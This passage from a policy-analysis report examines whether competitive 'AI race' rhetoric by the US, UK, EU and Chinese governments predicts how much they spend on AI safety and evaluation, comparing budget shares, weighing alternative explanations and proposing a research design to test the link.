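of them. If the 87% covers every paragraph and the shared documents had the same mix, the annotators did no better on paragraphs than chance. They did much better on whole documents. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.77.

Lawmakers' statements are more directly connected to the budget than news coverage is. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) used keyword lists to classify 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted from 2017 to 2019. The share that mentioned international competition rose from about zero to about 25%, while the share that mentioned ethics rose from about zero to about 50%. Members took up both subjects at once, so a single scale from "race" to "safety" would misdescribe their rhetoric.

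National strategies show the same mixture. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 strategies available in English. Becoming a leader in AI was a goal in 59 of them and ethical use was a principle in 68, so at least 53 contained both. National security was a goal in only 15. Because about four in five strategies had the goal of leading, its presence or absence cannot predict much about budgets.

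*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) comes closest to connecting rhetoric with funding. Two coders rated how explicitly each of about 20 strategies linked its goals to policy tools, with a kappa of 0.72. The strategies linked economic competitiveness most strongly to funding and the creation of new institutions. But the ratings cover only the texts, so a strategy that repeatedly promised money for competitiveness would score high even if the government never paid it.

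Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated tone and safety content in the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, and also studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements. They classed each strategy's tone as enthusiastic, cautious or instrumental (treating AI as a tool that needs managing). Every strategy put a high emphasis on development. Nigeria and Morocco rated high on safety, and six countries rated low. Governments mostly discussed near-term problems such as disinformation and biased algorithms. Three of the four enthusiastic national strategies rated low on safety, while neither of the two cautious ones did.

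That pattern is not evidence about budgets, though it might suggest that eagerness for AI reduces caution. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain goals a government cannot carry out, and that they did not measure implementation. Nigeria could have a detailed risk framework and no money for testing, while Egypt could fund a laboratory that its strategy never mentions. The tone ratings also measure enthusiasm for AI rather than rivalry with another state. Iluobe and Selvan do not report how often two readers gave the same rating, and a reader's overall impression of a document could have affected its scores for both tone and safety. The choice of text also affects the ratings, since Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety but its speeches rated low.

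### Comparing the four governments

The next table collects the amounts from the individual cases. The low and high shares differ because they use different definitions of safety or different totals. The true share could fall outside this range, since every government has some safety spending that outsiders cannot identify.

| Budget and period | Stated framing | Safety and evaluation money | Capability money | Low share | High share |
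|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian AI research, FY2025 | Leadership while managing risk, then "global dominance" | $10–47 million | $1.56–1.59 billion | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| US military AI, FY2027 request | Staying ahead of adversaries | $0.11–4.6 billion | $98.0–102.5 billion | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| UK plans, 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Growth and "national AI champions" | £240 million | £2.10–3.36 billion | 6.7% | 10.3% |
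| UK measures of October 2026 | Security, sovereignty and leading in safety | £160–479 million | £206–525 million | 23% | 70% |
| EU common budget, one year around 2026 | "Global race for leadership" and trustworthy AI | €4–16.5 million, plus an unknown amount of research | About €1 billion | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| China, current | Leading in AI, paired with security | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

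The American civilian total uses core AI research outside the Pentagon and DARPA because NITRD counts it the same way for every agency. The low share counts only CAISI as safety, and the high share counts all of NIST's core AI work. The total leaves out the Genesis Mission's $5 billion, which covers several years. The military total combines the one-time request for AI and autonomy with the operational test account. Most of that account pays for testing other weapons, so the true low share for the military could be under 0.1%.

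For the British plans, the total is the Action Plan money plus UKRI's AI budget, given as a range because the two may overlap. All of UKRI's AI funding is counted as capability spending. The October row uses the sums ministers itemized at the time, including those added on Budget day. The EU total is the annual spending target, because the Commission and its auditors disagree about how much the EU has spent. The EU's safety figure covers the AI Office's safety staff and technical contracts but not Horizon Europe's research. For China, the only detailed total for public AI research dates from 2018, and no official figure separates out safety spending.

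Each share compares amounts in one currency, so exchange rates don't affect it. They matter only for comparing amounts between countries, as when AISI's budget is converted to dollars at October 2026 rates.

Differences in the number of years covered complicate funding comparisons more than differences in currency do. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put announced funding for the American safety institute below that of Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore. But some of the other governments had announced money for several years, and the group conceded that annual figures would move the United States up to the middle at best. It also had to assume that the EU's initial budget would last five years. If it was meant to last three, the EU's annual figure would be two-thirds higher.

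The funding shares don't establish that race rhetoric reduces safety funding. Britain has the highest shares and talks less about defeating a rival than the United States does, which seems to support that view, but the EU names no enemy either and its share is about as low as the American one. The two British rows also differ more from each other than the British plans differ from American civilian research. Only three governments have a share to compare, so even an exact match between their order by rhetoric and their order by safety share would occur by chance one time in six.

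### The same budget lines over time

Following one budget line over several years is a stronger test, because the legislature and the accounting rules stay much the same.

| Line | Language | Money before | Money after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 | $10 million (FY2025) | At most $10 million (FY2026) |
| CAISI | Promises of dominance continued | At most $10 million (FY2026) | $27 million (FY2027 request) |
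| AISI | Dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025 | £66 million (2025-26) | £60 million a year planned |
| AISI | Talk of growth and leadership continued | £60 million a year planned | £60 million a year plus £120 million over an unstated period |
| Pentagon operational test account | Rivalry taken for granted throughout | $336.1 million (FY2026) | $112.4 million (FY2027 request) |

Neither budget changed much soon after the new names were adopted, and the largest changes in funding came while the language stayed the same. Something other than race rhetoric must therefore have moved these budgets, whether the rhetoric helps or harms safety funding. This does not prove that the rhetoric has no effect, because when two factors influence a budget and only one changes, the budget will change with that one, however strong the other is.

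The answer also depends on how much time one allows for a renaming to affect funding. Congress had settled CAISI's FY2025 money before the renaming, so only one of the center's three flat years was decided under the new name. The President's FY2026 request also came a month before the renaming, and the first request after it, for FY2027, would nearly triple the center's funding. In Britain, ministers published plans to trim AISI's budget eight months after renaming it and announced a large increase 20 months after. The renamings therefore look neutral or harmful over a short period but helpful over a longer one. Dating the change from the FY2026 submission, in which NIST already promised dominance, would give yet another answer.

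Comparing proposals for the same budget line in the same year avoids the problem of delay. For FY2027 the President requested $7 million more for CAISI than a House bill would authorize, although both documents promised American leadership.

The new names predict changes in the offices' work, such as CAISI's comparisons with foreign models, better than they predict the amounts.

### Other explanations for the changes

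Security incidents could explain the British increase, which came three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. But the hack cannot explain the President's April request for CAISI or Jay Obernolte's call for $100 million, which he first made in June.

Tight budgets explain much about American science funding but very little about funding for the two testing institutes, CAISI and Britain's AISI. CAISI would grow while most of NIST shrank, and Britain planned in 2025 to trim AISI while most science budgets rose. Tight budgets are a more plausible explanation for the cuts to the Pentagon's test office, because saving money was one of Hegseth's reasons for shrinking it.

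An office that already has staff and equipment can use new money sooner than one without them. This may explain much of the funding gap between AISI, which grew out of a £100 million taskforce, and CAISI, which started with $10 million. If legislatures mostly adjust last year's budget, such a gap can last for years. But capacity does not explain the recent changes well. NIST left a quarter of its FY2025 AI money uncommitted and still asked for more, while ministers planned to trim AISI's budget when it was already well established.

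Party control seems to affect the wording more than the amounts. CAISI had the same $10 million under Biden and Trump, and in Britain a Labour government first planned to cut AISI's funding and then announced an increase. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) documents talk of a race among both Republicans and Democrats. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, used the idea to argue for more coal power, and Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, for tighter controls on chip exports. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it.

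A politician's party could still determine what they use race rhetoric to fund. According to Abiri, both parties want to stay ahead of China, but Republicans warn against regulatory overreach while Democrats argue that good guardrails can help innovation. Race rhetoric might therefore lead one party to fund testing more than the other. These differences could grow if AI policy becomes more partisan. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines that possibility through a survey of 129 state legislators.

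*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that directly tested whether legislators respond to language about an AI race. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff sent about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with an email that only introduced the organization that sent it. Messages about economic and geopolitical stakes did no better than messages about social and ethical harm among legislators of either party.

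Schiff and Schiff assigned the emails at random, so legislators' existing interests cannot explain the result. But the outcomes were clicks and webinar attendance, which take a legislator almost no effort. By contrast, an appropriator who gives more money to testing usually has to give less to something else.

Lobbying is a more plausible explanation for capability money than for safety money. Companies that sell AI to the government profit if officials believe in a race. Transformer reports that Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. There is less evidence that lobbying for CAISI worked, since the center's budget stayed flat after advocates sent their first letter, and they sent their second after the President's request.

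Researchers can use hearings to trace lobbyists' arguments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, for ideas through which industry might influence legislation. A researcher could check whether phrases from such testimony later appear in bills, but would also need to know which of those bills led to funding to connect the phrases to it.

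Regulation is the best explanation for the EU's low share, because the AI Act makes developers pay for much of the testing. It cannot explain the gap between Britain and the United States, because the main institutes in both countries test models under voluntary agreements. Regulation also makes public budgets a misleading measure of total safety spending. If a government pays for more enforcement while delaying some rules, as the Commission proposed in 2025, public safety spending can rise in the same year that companies spend less on compliance.

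### Why four governments are too few

Rhetoric and the six rival explanations make seven possible influences on safety funding. With only four governments, a statistical model that includes almost any three of the seven will fit the data perfectly, whether or not those three had any effect. Using several years of data for each government helps, but the British and American institutes were only founded in 2023 and have been through very few budget decisions.

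Governments also copy each other. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, and Faveri and Bhasin found that national strategies are converging on similar economic goals. If one government adopted its language because another did, the two provide less evidence about whether rhetoric predicts funding than two governments that decided independently.

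The most serious difficulty is that rhetoric and money may share a cause. When models become much more capable, officials may worry more both about rivals who have them and about the models themselves. Suppose that one extra point of race rhetoric, on some scale, cuts a safety budget by $0.5 million. Suppose also that one extra point of alarm about AI's abilities adds a point of race rhetoric and, separately, $2 million of safety money. If alarm accounts for half of the variation in rhetoric, a comparison that ignores alarm will find a slope of

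−0.5 + 2 × ½ = +0.5.

Each extra point of rhetoric would appear to add $0.5 million to the budget when it was actually reducing it. A new leader who changes both the vocabulary and the spending priorities could mislead researchers in the same way.

Funding decisions can also shape the rhetoric if officials set the amounts before they choose the words, as they may have done with the FY2026 budget request and the later AI Action Plan.

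### A feasible study

Much of the text needed for a better study has already been collected. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a set of more than 1,000 AI laws, bills and other documents from CSET's archive. Each document has a score from 1 to 3 for how fully it covers each of 24 kinds of risk. The archive includes most federal laws and bills on AI since 2020 but generally leaves out laws that are not specifically about AI, so a researcher would probably have to add the appropriations bills and explanatory statements, where CAISI's $10 million appears. The existing scores measure attention to risk, so the researcher would also have to score the documents for competitive rhetoric.

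The study could follow about 30 budget lines from FY2019 to FY2027, including CAISI, NIST's other programs, NSF's AI research and the Pentagon's test office. It would have four steps:

1. Record what the President requested for each line, what each chamber proposed, what Congress enacted and what the agency spent.
2. Remove the amounts from the text that justifies each line, so that coders cannot guess the outcome. Then score the text separately for competition, security, safety and the wish to lead in safety.
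3. Have two people score a sample that contains plenty of competitive passages, and report kappa as well as simple agreement.
4. Use a language model to score the rest, and check it against the human scores.

For the last step, the prompts could follow those in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025), which ask whether a sentence from a parliamentary speech on AI promotes a particular view of AI, and why. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores policies on five goals, including safety, national security and industrial policy. They warn that scores from commercial language models vary with the prompt and the model, so the researcher should choose both in advance and keep them fixed.

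The researcher could then estimate

growth = year effect + *c*·*S* + *β*·*R* + *δ*·*R*·*S* + error,

where growth is the yearly change in a line's enacted money, *R* is its competition score, and *S* is 1 for a safety line and 0 for a capability line. The year effect removes anything that raises or lowers all the lines together, and *c* allows safety lines to grow at a different rate whatever the rhetoric. The competition score should come from documents that officials published before Congress settled the amount. Suppose *β* is 0.10 and *δ* is −0.04. One extra point of rhetoric would then go with growth that is 10 percentage points faster for capability lines and 6 points faster for safety lines. Safety offices would have more money but a smaller share, so both the increase view and the mildest version of the reduction view would be partly right.

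Sudden events with known dates could help separate the effect of rhetoric from other causes. House appropriators approved their FY2027 bill two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and the Senate committee released its version almost four months after. Suppose the Senate committee turns out to give CAISI 60% more than the House committee, but NIST's other laboratory programs only 10% more. The difference would suggest that the incident mattered, although the two committees might have disagreed about CAISI anyway. A rival's breakthrough, such as DeepSeek's release of R1, is harder to interpret, because it gives officials a new model to worry about as well as a new reason to talk about a race.

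The design's biggest weakness is its small number of safety lines. Thirty lines over nine years would give up to 270 observations, but if only five fund safety, the estimate of *δ* depends on the history of five offices. State budgets could add cases.

Researchers could also repeat Schiff and Schiff's experiment with money as the outcome. State legislators or their budget staff could read a randomly assigned argument for AI testing, based on competition, security or safety, and then divide a fixed sum between testing and computing. Their answers would be hypothetical, but every dollar they gave to testing would come from computing.
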